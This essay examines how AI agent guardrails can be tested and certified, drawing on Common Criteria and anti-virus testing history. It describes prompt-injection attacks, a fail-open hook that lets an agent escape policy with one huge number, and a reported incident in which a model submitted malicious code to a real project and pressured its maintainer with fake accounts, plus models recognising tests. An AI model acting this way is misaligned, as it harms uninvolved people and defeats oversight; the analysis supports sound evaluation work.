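- Recording it is difficult on an encrypted connection. If the evaluator types a wrong password, the captured traffic shows only that the connection closed.

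Even cryptographic libraries signal a rejected key through different error types and return codes, as the ML-KEM protocol paper points out, so a tester must decide in advance which signals count as a rejection.

These difficulties also apply to guardrails, whose function is to refuse. If the email assistant doesn't forward the password-reset link, the cause may be the guardrail, a model refusal or a mail server timeout. The tester can tell these causes apart only from a record of the guardrail's input and decision.

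### Why a guardrail has no answer key

No standard defines a malicious email the way NIST defines an invalid signature. "Please forward the reset link to Dana" is a legitimate request from the user but an attack if it appears in a stranger's invoice. Whether the guardrail should block it depends on who wrote it, what the user asked for and who Dana is.

A list of forbidden wordings doesn't help much either, because an attacker can always reword the instruction. Even a suite with a thousand variants omits an unlimited number of others, and no calculation can determine whether a new variant is an attack.

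An agent's outputs also vary between runs. Most language models choose each word partly at random, so an assistant may ignore a hidden instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. A laboratory therefore needs to run each test more than once, which is unnecessary for a hash function because the same input always produces the same output.

The result also depends on the software around the guardrail, so the same permissions file would pass a test in one coding tool and do almost nothing in another. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system that translates one set of agent permissions into the formats of seven coding tools. Claude Code reads the list of allowed tools at the start of a session and rejects anything else. Cursor runs a check before dangerous shell commands. Codex, Windsurf and two others had little or no enforcement of their own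 at that level when Madatha compared them.

A guardrail's effect on task completion also depends on the model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested the same guardrail with several models. With the guardrail, the completion rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rose by 4.4 percentage points, while that of a larger one, Qwen3.8-27B, fell by 6.5 points. A laboratory that measured this effect with only one of these models would have misled customers who use the other.

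### What 300 clean runs can show

Without an answer key, a laboratory can still attack the assistant many times and count how many attacks succeed. If it makes 300 attempts and the guardrail stops them all, the true success rate of the attacks could still be above zero, because 300 attempts can miss a rare failure.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, that is 4.9%. A guardrail that let through 1% of attacks or more would therefore block all 300 less than 5% of the time, so 300 failures show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the approximate 95% bound. If one attack of the 300 had succeeded, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

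An attack success rate of 1% can still leave a substantial risk, because an attacker can try repeatedly, and sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. For 100 attempts, it is 63%.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. A guardrail that blocks none of the 300 legitimate emails in a test may still block up to 1% of legitimate emails in use. In an office that handles 2,000 legitimate emails a day, that would be up to 20 blocked emails daily.

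The bound of 1% also assumes that the 300 runs were independent, which is often false. Laboratories repeat tests because agents behave differently from run to run, and AMTSO, the security industry's testing-standards body, has its own rules for these repeats. But repeating one scenario gives little evidence about how the agent will behave in others. The table shows how much this matters. Each row is a test of 300 runs in which no attack succeeded.

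| Design of the test | 95% upper bound on the average success rate in the same scenarios | 95% upper bound for a new scenario of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, once each | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 scenarios, ten times each | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 scenario, 300 times | 1.0% | 95% |

The cautious figure of 9.5% comes from treating the test as 30 observations instead of 300, since 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%. If all scenarios were equally hard for the guardrail, every run would count as a separate observation and the bound would stay at 1%. But some hidden instructions may work every time and others never, in which case nine of the ten runs of each scenario add nothing. The laboratory cannot tell from a clean record which is true. To claim 1% for new scenarios without assuming anything about them, it needs to test 299 different ones.

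Model refusals shrink the sample further. Suppose the model ignored 280 of the 300 hidden instructions by itself, so the guardrail faced only 20 attacks. If the guardrail stopped all 20, the upper bound on the share of attacks it lets through is about 14%, even if every run was independent. A customer with a model that follows hidden instructions more often would depend on that weaker bound.

These bounds apply only to attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the test cases, so they do not cover an attacker who searches for weak points. Suppose one wording in a thousand gets past the guardrail, and works every time it is used. A laboratory that tries 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker with a copy of the guardrail can try several thousand wordings overnight, find one that works and send only that. Even if the laboratory calculated its bound correctly,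 the attacker's success rate is then close to 100%.

Cryptography has the same problem with rare failures. Random testing would almost certainly have missed the elliptic fault that occurs once in four billion messages. Wycheproof could test for it systematically because the standard shows which inputs are special, but nobody has such a guide for ordinary language.

### Rules that block a tool call

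Some guardrails judge tool calls instead of text. *NOMOS* (2026) distinguishes these gates from guardrails that judge text, such as Llama Guard, which sorts prompts and responses into categories of unsafe content.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the name of the tool, the arguments of the call and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". The gate uses no language model, so the same inputs always give the same output. For the email assistant, a gate might reject any call to send email to an address that is not in the user's address book. A laboratory can write down the right answer for any address and any address book, so it can check this gate with a known-answer test.

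A fixed test suite still needs well-chosen cases. Checking only the tool's name is rarely enough. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that the agent may use only up to a limit. Every violating call in its benchmark uses a permitted tool, so a guardrail has to examine the amount, the resource or the state of the account to catch the violation.

Several teams have recently tested such gates. Madatha's system blocks dangerous commands and refuses altered agent files. Madatha injected 10 altered files, 15 agents with excessive permissions and 20 forbidden commands or file paths, and the system caught every one. Madatha cautions that the tests confirm only that hand-written detectors match inputs made for them to detect, and that the results carry "no information about field effectiveness".

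LEANGUARD expresses its policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without a guardrail carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With LEANGUARD in place, agents attempted 1,702 calls that it stopped. Agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without LEANGUARD and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference small enough to be chance. When it refused calls without explanation, they completed 68.9%, which was a real loss. LEANGUARD cannot work out the effect of some tools, including shell commands, which are among the most powerful tools an agent can have.

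Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, offers the most detailed conformance test of this kind, on a system called Oathpost that Shaw also built. Oathpost applies one policy at four places where a company might check an agent's actions:

- in the agent's own code
- in a gateway in front of its tools
- in a proxy on its network connection
- in a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call

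All four send the proposed call to one decision service, which returns "allow" or "deny" and keeps a record. A company that writes a rule once expects it to hold at all four.

Shaw replayed the suite's cases at each place, along with 1,360 program-generated cases. The generated cases needed no answer key because, as with the split messages in KLEE, the tester only had to check that the results agreed. The decision, the reasons and the record matched in all 1,865 comparisons with the results from the agent's own code.

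Five generated cases never reached the decision service. One rule in the test policy capped the number of search results at 100, so a request for 10^30 results should have failed everywhere. It failed at three of the places, but the hook could not process whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more and stopped before requesting a decision. If the operator had set the system to fail closed, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. If the system was set to fail open, which is Oathpost's default, nothing stopped the call and only an error counter went up, so an agent could escape the policy by writing one very large number.

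This closely resembles the CoreCrypto case. The rule and the decision service were both right, but the code between them failed on a number larger than its author had expected, and none of the hand-written test cases had tried one that large. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* also fail open, so that a crashed gate does not block legitimate work. That is a reasonable choice for a product that has to stay useful, but it gives an attacker a reason to look for inputs that crash the gate. A laboratory would have to cause such crashes on purpose, which is the kind of test Patel found hardest to stage.

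The matching results cover only part of the suite, because the hook could not carry 1,188 (77%) of the 1,540 cases that the decision service could evaluate. Most of that gap came from how Shaw's suite had set up the test, not from the hook itself. Even so, a certificate that reported only "no differences found" would omit the fact that these cases never ran at the hook.

Shaw also tested the suite itself by deliberately introducing faults into Oathpost. The suite flagged all 2,660 combinations of a test case and a fault that applied to it. In 217 of them, the fault dropped part of the request on its way to the decision service. In 97 of those, the final decision didn't change, so a tester who checked only whether the guardrail blocked the call would have missed the fault. The suite caught it because it also compared the recorded request. The suite did less well when Shaw made small changes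 to the code that evaluates the rules. About a quarter of the changed versions that loaded passed every case, though some of those changes may not have affected how the code behaves.

Oathpost is one system, and its author tested it on invented requests, so the numbers don't apply to other products. They do show that a laboratory can test a deterministic gate much as it tests a cipher, including how the gate behaves on extreme inputs.

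Conformance tests don't show whether the rule itself prevents harm. The address-book gate could pass all of them and still fail the user. An attacker might send a friendly question first, wait for the user to save the address, and attack a week later. The gate would then correctly apply its rule and let the assistant send the reset link. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests conformance and usefulness separately. It first checks that the released code applies the policy as written and only then runs a benchmark to see whether the policy is useful, so a good benchmark score cannot make up for a conformance failure.

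### Classifiers that judge text

A learned classifier is different, even if it gives the same email the same score every time, just as a hash function gives the same file the same hash. The laboratory could record that score and check that every installed copy reproduces it. This would confirm that the customer has the right version, but not that the score is correct, because no specification defines what score the email should get.

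Small changes in how an action is written can alter a guardrail's verdict. Shaw cites ToolRosetta, an experiment that showed guardrails the same action written either as program code or as a shell command. On one benchmark, four of five specialised guardrails had false-positive rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher for the shell version. Guardrails built on the most capable general models stayed stable. A laboratory that tested only the code version would have reported a false-positive rate that customers could not rely on.

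Many products combine the two kinds of guardrail. In the email assistant, a classifier might score each incoming message, and a gate might block outgoing mail when the score is above a threshold. A laboratory can test much of this exactly. It can check that every message reaches the classifier, that a score above the threshold always blocks outgoing mail, and that nothing goes out if the classifier crashes.

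The laboratory needs to test the classifier's judgement statistically, on messages that its developers have not seen. Once the laboratory publishes those messages, a vendor can train the classifier on them, and a perfect score on the same set is then little evidence of how the classifier will handle new attacks.

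## How do products come to be built for the test?

Training a classifier on published test messages is one form of teaching to the test, but the phrase also covers practices with very different effects. A vendor may rehearse the published tests and fix whatever fails, which usually gives customers a better product, at least when the tests are thorough. Vendors may also help write the requirements and steer them towards what their products already do. A vendor may also give the tester a special version, or sell a product that behaves differently under test conditions.

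### Rehearsing a published exam

Patel writes that in Common Criteria evaluations "the exam is published," because anyone can read the test activities, which are the steps an evaluator follows to check each requirement.

The device that accepted only nine of its twelve listed cipher suites shows why this helps. An engineer with ordinary tools could have found the three missing suites before the evaluation began and corrected either the product or the security target. When the laboratory finds them instead, the vendor pays for retesting, the amended document goes back to the reviewers, and the sale is delayed. Patel argues on economic grounds that preparing means running a known list once, while no one can predict the cost of a failed evaluation. Many first-time vendors don't know that the list is public.

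Publishing the tests is also fairer. If the tests were secret, vendors that could hire former evaluators would pass more easily, for reasons unrelated to security. A vendor that fails a published test can repeat it and dispute the result, and a buyer can find out what a pass means.

Rehearsing the tests can do harm when they cover the requirement poorly. It is mostly harmless for a hash function, but if a vendor adjusts its guardrail until it blocks 200 published emails, the guardrail may block only those 200.

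Tests can also be limited in places that a vendor can predict. Patel gives the example of a device that makes encrypted connections as both a server and a client. To test the server side, the evaluator's computer starts the connection and can vary every detail. The client side is harder to test because the device starts the connection and may offer no way to control how. Patel sometimes had to copy the test tools onto the device to get around this. Test activities must also work for every product in a class, so they tend to focus on what all of those products can do. A vendor that prepares only for the evaluation has little reason to examine the parts that evaluators can test only lightly.

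### Vendors who help to write the requirements

It makes sense to involve the companies that make a product in writing its protection profile because they know it well, but they also gain the most from favourable wording. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson argues that sponsoring firms design profiles "to rig the market".

Some of Anderson's examples are requirements that miss the real danger. A 1999 profile for cash machines left out many already well-known problems. Smartcard profiles concentrate on keeping the chip's design secret, through confidentiality agreements and waste shredding. But most attackers probed the chip or measured its power consumption, which they could do without the design.

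Vendors can also gain from a requirement that is too strict. According to Anderson, smartcard firms pressed laboratories to demand that makers of any cryptographic product develop it on computers cut off from outside networks, as an intelligence agency would. That is a serious inconvenience for ordinary technology companies, which keep their code on cloud services such as GitHub. It is also an imperfect defence, since the Stuxnet malware reached isolated machines in Iran. Anderson believes the smartcard firms wanted the inconvenience to keep out makers of hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant computers that hold keys for banks.

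Collaborative protection profiles, which began to appear in 2015, were meant to stop this gaming, since no firm could shape them alone. Five years later, Anderson concluded that vendors had completely captured Common Criteria outside Europe. Japanese firms, for example, were selling certified fax machines that don't encrypt faxes. The certificate means only that the machine behaves as people expect a fax machine to.

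Having competitors write requirements together stops them from writing rules against one another, but they still share an interest in requirements that all their products already meet. Exact conformance makes this more serious because a security target may add nothing to the profile. A vendor whose product exceeds the profile's requirements therefore can't have the extra protection evaluated under it.

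Anderson's account of the firms' motives is one expert's interpretation, and the chapter gives no figures for how often vendors weakened a requirement. A modest requirement can also be sensible, since no existing product could be certified against a profile that demanded too much. But a buyer can't tell from reading a profile whether a requirement is modest for that reason or because it serves the vendor.

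The same thing could happen with guardrails. If most companies in a working group sell products that scan text, they might agree on a profile that requires text scanning and leaves tool calls to the environment. All their products could then pass without having to stop the email assistant from pasting a password-reset link into a meeting invitation.

### The anti-virus tests of 2015

In one well-documented case, anti-virus products behaved differently for testers. On 30 April 2015, three leading independent testers accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting products that differed from those its customers used. In a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, they revoked all the certifications and rankings Qihoo had received that year.

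Qihoo's product contained four detection engines, including its own, QVM, and one licensed from another security company, Bitdefender. Every copy submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the testers could determine, the copies generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. The testers said those settings gave users considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

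Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it left the Bitdefender engine off by default because most of its users had less powerful computers, and that anyone could switch the engine on. The testers, however, said Qihoo had confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests, and had also admitted to other adjustments, such as sending the product's online queries to servers closer to the laboratories. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that the company denied supplying a different version and withdrew from all three testers' programmes.

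Qihoo's defence deserves some sympathy, because customers often run Common Criteria products outside the evaluated configuration too. But a careful buyer can look up that configuration. Readers of an anti-virus ranking would assume it described the product they were about to install. The testers wanted default settings because most users never change them.

Qihoo responded by accusing two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The testers found the names of several test laboratories in all three companies' products. They found no evidence that this gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and they accepted both companies' explanations.

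AV-TEST then turned from its protection tests to its speed tests and announced that another company's product was skipping certain files and programs because of their names. This makes a scanner faster, but it might also skip malware that uses one of those names. A few days later, the testers identified the company as Tencent. In *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that Tencent's performance had improved significantly from one month to the next.

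Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* reports the testers' finding that Tencent had made changes designed to improve its speed ratings. The testers concluded that these changes did little for ordinary users and could even weaken their protection, and they revoked the affected awards.

Tencent threatened to sue AV-TEST. Wu Bo, a manager at Tencent, told China Daily that the company, unlike Qihoo, had submitted exactly the product that users received. Wu also argued that a remarkable gain in speed was worth a minimal loss of security (He, 2015, *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims*).

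Wu was right that users had the same product. The testers had found the changes in all recent public versions, so a tester who compared the submitted copy with the one on sale would have found nothing wrong. The comparison works better in a case like Qihoo's, but only if the tester gets the product as an ordinary customer would, because some copies with Qihoo's test settings were on pages of its website that appeared to be public.

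A former anti-virus developer who commented on Cluley's article blamed the testers. The commenter argued that if a product could recognise the test by its file names, the testers should have renamed the files, which takes seconds. They should also have downloaded or bought the product themselves, because the point of a test is to avoid having to trust the vendor. These are good suggestions, but they don't excuse a vendor that weakens its customers' protection to improve a score.

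Some special versions have a legitimate use. Evaluators sometimes need a modified build to make a device fail on purpose, but then they are testing something slightly different from the product on sale. Patel would rather have vendors build documented ways of triggering such failures into the normal product.

A vendor could more easily arrange special treatment for a guardrail that runs on its own servers. The laboratory sends text to the guardrail and receives a verdict, so it has no copy to compare with the customer's. The vendor knows which account belongs to the laboratory and could give that account a stricter setting or a larger model. This could start without any plan to deceive, if an engineer turns up the sensitivity for the evaluation but leaves customers on a looser setting because the strict one blocks too much legitimate email.

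### Guardrails that do well on familiar prompts

A guardrail can also end up fitted to a test unintentionally. Developers train classifiers on public collections of attacks, and researchers often compare the finished products on similar collections.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measured how much this might matter by giving several guardrail models 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that the researchers had written themselves. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best score on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Every other model also did substantially worse on the new prompts.

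The drop is far too large to be chance, because even with only 145 prompts, the margin of error around 33.8% is about 8 percentage points either way. A single combined score would have hidden most of the problem. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy on all 1,445 prompts was still about 85%, because nine-tenths of them were public.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from familiarity. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones placed harmful requests in a professional context, which made them harder to recognise. A guardrail with no prior exposure to either set might also have done worse on the new one. To separate the two effects, researchers would need new prompts written in the old style. The distinction matters less to a buyer, because attackers can use whichever style works.

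*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) comes closer to isolating familiarity. It studied classifiers trained on a mixture of datasets to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. In the usual test, researchers train on some prompts from each dataset and test on the rest, so the classifier has already seen other prompts from the same sources. In the stricter test, they leave a whole dataset out of training and test on that.

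The paper reports the results as AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One representative classifier, built on the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. It therefore ranked about one pair of malicious and harmless prompts in 250 wrongly in the usual test, and about one in 11 in the stricter test.

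The likely explanation is that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the datasets. If most of the harmless prompts in a collection come from one website and share its formatting, a classifier can score well by detecting that formatting. Fresh prompts from the same website will not expose the mistake. A laboratory therefore needs test messages that the vendor hasn't seen and that come from a different source than the vendor's training data.

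Some newer guardrails appear to handle unfamiliar data better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that ARBITER, trained on individual datasets, achieved strong results on others. *UniGuard* (2026) reports better performance on records of agents' actions and on policies that the operator supplies, while scoring almost the same on eight standard benchmarks as the model it was built from.

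These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the gap has closed. Both guardrails were compared on established datasets, which are an easier test than new prompts written to be different. Many of the prompts are also harmful requests from users rather than instructions hidden in an agent's email, so the figures may not carry over to the email assistant.

Adaptive testing adds evidence about how a guardrail performs against someone who learns from each failed attempt. Even a new set of prompts can't provide that evidence if it is fixed in advance.

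### Models that recognise the test

In the newest version of the problem, the model that runs the agent may behave better than in normal use when it detects signs of a test. This can happen even if nobody at the company planned it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world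 harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether other models would do the same. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target, a history of failed attempts, and a chance to attack an uninvolved third party. The table shows how eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to a third party | Main reason it gave when it did not | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fake |
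|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful | Under 10% |
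| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models seem much safer than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model stays within its limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the newer models' improvement to better alignment, because the models may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

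Suspicion can also make a model more likely to attack, because a model that thinks the whole environment is simulated may believe nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's attacks were still outside its assigned task, but its 32% could overstate what it would do on the real internet, so the researchers left it out of their closer study of the original incident.

GPT-5.5's clean record can be misread in a different way. It never tried to deliver an attack, but the main reason given in its output was that something blocked it, so it might have scored differently on an easier target. Patel describes the same problem with a device that rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error.

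Asking a model questions can't replace observing what it does. The researchers replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A test that relied on the model's answers would have missed most of this behaviour.

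The researchers inferred what the models suspected from their written reasoning and answers to questions, so they may have missed cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down. All the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, so the rates may be different for an agent that answers email.

When a model detects that it is being tested, the guardrail tester has much the same problem as when a model refuses. The email assistant's model may identify the laboratory's mailbox as fake and ignore the hidden instruction, but follow it in a real office, where it detects no sign of a test.

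A model can also mistake real life for a test, which can mislead a guardrail that relies on the agent's own explanation. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its own similar incident, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A gate that checks only the tool call and its destination would not be misled by the agent's reasoning.

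## What happens when the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator?

A tester must investigate closely to catch a vendor that submits a special version for testing or fits its guardrail to familiar prompts. A commercial laboratory that investigates this closely may lose the vendor's business. The earliest American scheme avoided this conflict because the government did the testing itself.

The idea of expert evaluation came from a 1970 report to the US Defense Department, in which a task force under Willis Ware called for experts to inspect every computer that would process classified information. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that these experts were to act for the head of the department responsible for the computer. The people who would suffer from a careless evaluation would therefore be in charge of it.

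### Evaluation at public expense

The Orange Book of 1983 put this recommendation into practice. Engineers at a new centre inside the NSA examined and graded commercial operating systems at taxpayers' expense.

The evaluators showed their independence in the first round of results. A draft of the Orange Book had named RACF, IBM's access-control software, as a candidate for grade C2, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1, the lowest passing grade. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that discussion at the time centred on data left over from deleted files. RACF did not guarantee that new files would be free of it, and IBM's engineers thought that adding this protection would slow the system too much. A competing product had the protection and earned C2. A laboratory paid by IBM would have had a reason to be more lenient.

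Vendors found the government evaluators slow and unpredictable. *Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) reports that a vendor needed a government sponsor to get a product into the process, which then often took two or three years. Certified products always lagged well behind the market. Vendors and evaluators also argued for years about what the Orange Book's terms meant. A 1988 entry on their shared online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

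Evaluators asked for much more design documentation than the Orange Book required at its lower grades, because they felt they couldn't understand the products without it. Vendors hired staff and contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't help the programmers. Checkbox compliance can therefore arise even when no commercial laboratory is involved.

Lipner's figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, about five a year, and some covered new versions of products already on the list. Only 15 were at B2 or above, the grades that mattered most to the scheme's designers. Few customers wanted such systems, and Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of its own system in 1990 for lack of a market. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later led Microsoft's work on secure software development, concludes that the scheme did more harm than good.

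### Europe lets the vendor hire the laboratory

The NSA's evaluators accepted products only from American vendors. European governments responded with their own criteria, ITSEC, partly to help their defence contractors compete with American suppliers. Under ITSEC, government laboratories evaluated products only for the highest grades. For lower grades, the vendor hired a government-licensed commercial laboratory.

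Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations, so in the early 1990s governments began to discuss a single scheme. The result, Common Criteria, kept the European model of using commercial laboratories, which officials hoped would bring more products into evaluation and lower the cost.

More products were evaluated once vendors chose and paid the evaluator. At the Orange Book's pace, the NSA would have needed almost 300 years to evaluate the 1,472 products on the Common Criteria list in 2020. But *Assurance and Sustainability* calls the European change "a pernicious innovation", because the government that would rely on the evaluation no longer arranged it; the vendor did. Vendors began to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest.

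### Why a lax evaluation pays

In their paper, Anderson and Fuloria advised the industrial control industry against Common Criteria certification, which some people in the industry were advocating. Their argument begins with the market for lemons. Suppose a town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, half are always breaking down and worth $1,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Nobody with a good car will sell at the average price of $1,500, so soon almost all the cars on sale are bad, and the price falls towards $1,000. A reliable certificate would solve this problem by letting owners of good cars prove what they were selling.

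A certificate's reliability depends on who bears the loss when it is wrong. By the time someone finds a flaw in a certified firewall, the laboratory has collected its fee and the vendor has made its sales, so the loss falls on the buyer or the buyer's customers. Anderson and Fuloria state the general rule that whoever guards a system won't work hard enough if someone else bears the loss when it fails.

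Competition between laboratories makes this worse. Strict and lenient laboratories lead to the same certificate, so a vendor that wants only the certificate will choose a lenient one. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to British school-leaving exams, which several companies sell. Schools enter their pupils for the exams they think are easiest, and by 2007 even the chief executive of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem. According to Murdoch and colleagues, laboratories that keep high standards complain that doing so has lost them business.

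Because countries recognise one another's certificates, a vendor can also choose a lenient country. *Assurance and Sustainability* says Germany has a reputation for almost impossibly difficult evaluations, the Netherlands is in the middle, and Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. An evaluation in Germany might cost three times as much as one in Hungary. Anderson adds that nobody can fix this because nobody inside the system can say it publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

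Governments are supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licences of careless laboratories. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, no matter how many flaws people later found in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues knew of none in 2012 either.

A dispute in the late 1990s shows why a government might hesitate to challenge a laboratory it has licensed. Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the design, with some loss of road safety, rather than challenge the evaluation and undermine confidence in its licensed laboratories. Withdrawing a laboratory's licence raises the same problem on a larger scale, because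 it casts doubt on every product the laboratory has passed.

If the certifier is lax enough, a certificate can even be a bad sign. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, examined websites with a seal from TRUSTe. According to Anderson and Fuloria, these sites were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random ones. Dishonest operators had found it cheaper to buy a seal than to change their behaviour. A certificate is informative only if a good vendor can get it more easily than a bad one. Edelman found that a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, had limited but positive value, so strictness seems to matter.

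Anderson and Fuloria explain the incentives convincingly, but their evidence is a collection of cases. They don't compare strict laboratories with lenient ones or estimate how many flaws a better-motivated laboratory would have found. Some of their cases would probably have turned out the same with any evaluator. For example, IBM's 4758, a hardware security module for banks, was the first product to reach level 4 of FIPS 140. Researchers later extracted its keys by attacking the software that ran on it, which the vendor had not submitted for certification, so a stricter examination of the hardware would not have helped.

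They propose giving control to whoever bears the loss. The owner of a power station loses money when a saboteur stops production, so it has good reason to want honest tests, and it has enough buying power to demand them. The oil company Shell, for instance, had agreed to push for one private certificate in its purchasing requirements. ABB, which funded Fuloria's research, makes control systems and already held that certificate for one of its products.

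Insurers have the same motive, since they pay for fires and burglaries. American insurers set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894, and the start-up AIUC now combines insurance with certification for AI agents. But Anderson notes that insurers' laboratories earn much of their income from testing fees, so the conflict of interest remains.

### The PIN pad and the paperclip

Card payments in British shops show what can happen when the loss falls on people who have no say in the evaluation. Customers pay by inserting a card into a PIN entry device and typing a PIN. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson describe buying the two most popular models on eBay to see whether they were as secure as the banks claimed.

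Neither device encrypted the PIN and card details it exchanged with the card. On one, the Ingenico i3300, a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and reach the connection with a paperclip. A compartment at the back had room to hide the recording equipment. With the stolen details, the criminal could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that still accepted magnetic stripes. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

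The protection profile for these devices required that tampering with a single one cost at least $25,000. The researchers needed "a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire and some creative thinking", according to their paper, which ITPro quotes in *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*.

Advertisements for the Ingenico device claimed that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the certification report and the name of the laboratory, both of which should be public for a Common Criteria certificate, but got neither. The device had no certificate. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it against a profile that the banking industry had written, but nobody had submitted the result to the government scheme. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had both sponsored the evaluation and approved the device. APACS called such devices "Common Criteria evaluated",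 not "certified", although some vendors ignored the distinction.

The researchers sent their findings to the organisations involved in November 2007. APACS asked its first questions on 22 February 2008, a day after learning that a BBC television programme would cover the research. It refused to withdraw its approval, and the devices stayed in use. Neither Visa, which had approved both models, nor Ingenico responded to the researchers' questions. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme at the time, said it had no knowledge of the device and was not responsible for it. Anderson and Fuloria say that a private company would have stopped the banks from using its trademark years earlier.

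Cardholders bore the consequences, because when they disputed a withdrawal, banks told them that someone had used their PIN, so they must have been careless or complicit. Murdoch and colleagues add that banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence that the system was secure, but often kept the reports secret. Without the report, a cardholder's expert can't find out what the laboratory failed to test.

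The banks' own association, not the vendor, sponsored the evaluation. That made little difference, because banks could pass much of the loss from an insecure device on to their customers and so had less reason to insist on a secure one. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory missed the attack, ignored it or decided that the profile didn't cover it.

Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for moving to commercial laboratories. They suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be completely free to choose the laboratory or the level of scrutiny when outsiders have to rely on the certificate.

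### What keeps a paid laboratory honest?

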